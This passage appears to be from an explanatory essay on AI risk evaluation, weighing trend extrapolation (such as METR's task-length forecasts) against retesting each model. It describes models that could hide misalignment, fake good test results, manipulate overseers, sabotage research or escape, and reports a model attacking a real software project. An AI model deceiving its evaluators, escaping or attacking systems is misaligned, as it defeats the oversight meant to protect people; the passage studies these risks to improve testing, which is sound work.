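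The most important assumption about untested levels is that models will try to hide and fail before any succeed. Anthropic accepts that a model could decide never to risk getting caught, and so leave no trace for months after release, but considers it very unlikely that models at or below the frontier of the time would reach that point without "intermediate failures" that revealed the danger. Jermyn similarly relies on the idea that between models that can't hide and models that can, there should be some that try and fail. A large jump in capability could skip those intermediate models.

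In April 2026, Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project in July, and other incidents came to light, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic had warned in its February report that the conclusion about Opus 4.6 might not carry over to a stronger model, and it did not. But Mythos 5's failure was the sort of visible intermediate failure that Anthropic had expected to come first.

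### Extrapolating from trends or testing afresh

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example of careful extrapolation. METR measured the length of software task the model could complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would take. Its best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected the task length OpenAI's models could reach by April 2026. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of growth rates and starting points, and allowed for OpenAI having had an equally capable model in-house for some time. The 97.5th percentile of the projections was 13 hours 25 minutes.

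METR judged that even 20 hours would be too little for a model to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to survive independently of people, so it concluded that models on the trend would pose low risk in these two ways. This assumed no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power. It also relied on assurances from OpenAI that METR hadn't verified, including that the training gave the model no incentive to mislead evaluators. METR did not assess the model's alignment, so the result is a bound on capability and doesn't show how the incentive to interfere would change.

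One reason to extrapolate is that some dangers arise before release. A model could sabotage research or escape while its developer is still testing it, so the developer needs some idea of the risk before the model exists. Frequent retesting can also make each test worse. Anthropic once reassessed models after every three months of accumulated improvements, and found that this pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly.

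Another reason comes from Jermyn's argument. A model with enough deceptive ability could fake a good result, so a new test of that model may be less trustworthy than a trend among models too weak to deceive their testers. If deceptive abilities never rose among those weaker models, that would be good evidence that the larger ones aren't hiding any.

The case for testing each model afresh is strongest for conduct. METR could extrapolate because the length of tasks that models can complete had grown fairly steadily for years. No comparable record exists for what models stand to gain by manipulating their overseers, and the theory gives several reasons why a trend in that gain might reverse. A trend fitted to the results of Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in the hundred scenarios would have predicted more attacks by Mythos 5.1, but the measured rate fell sharply. A trend fitted to OpenAI's models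 would have done better, but nobody could have known beforehand which company's trend would continue.

Reports can also go out of date quickly. The commentator Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August 2026 report described the situation on July 15, a delay that would have seemed fine a year earlier. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3%, and an unreleased internal model 62.8%. A company that waited for its next public release to test again would have missed the unreleased model's higher score.

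Developers already save checkpoints during training, so they can test at more closely spaced capability levels without building extra models. Testing these checkpoints for both conduct and ability, rather than testing only finished models, would also give developers a better chance of catching a model when it has begun to hide things but still does it badly, which is when Jermyn expects tests to be most informative.
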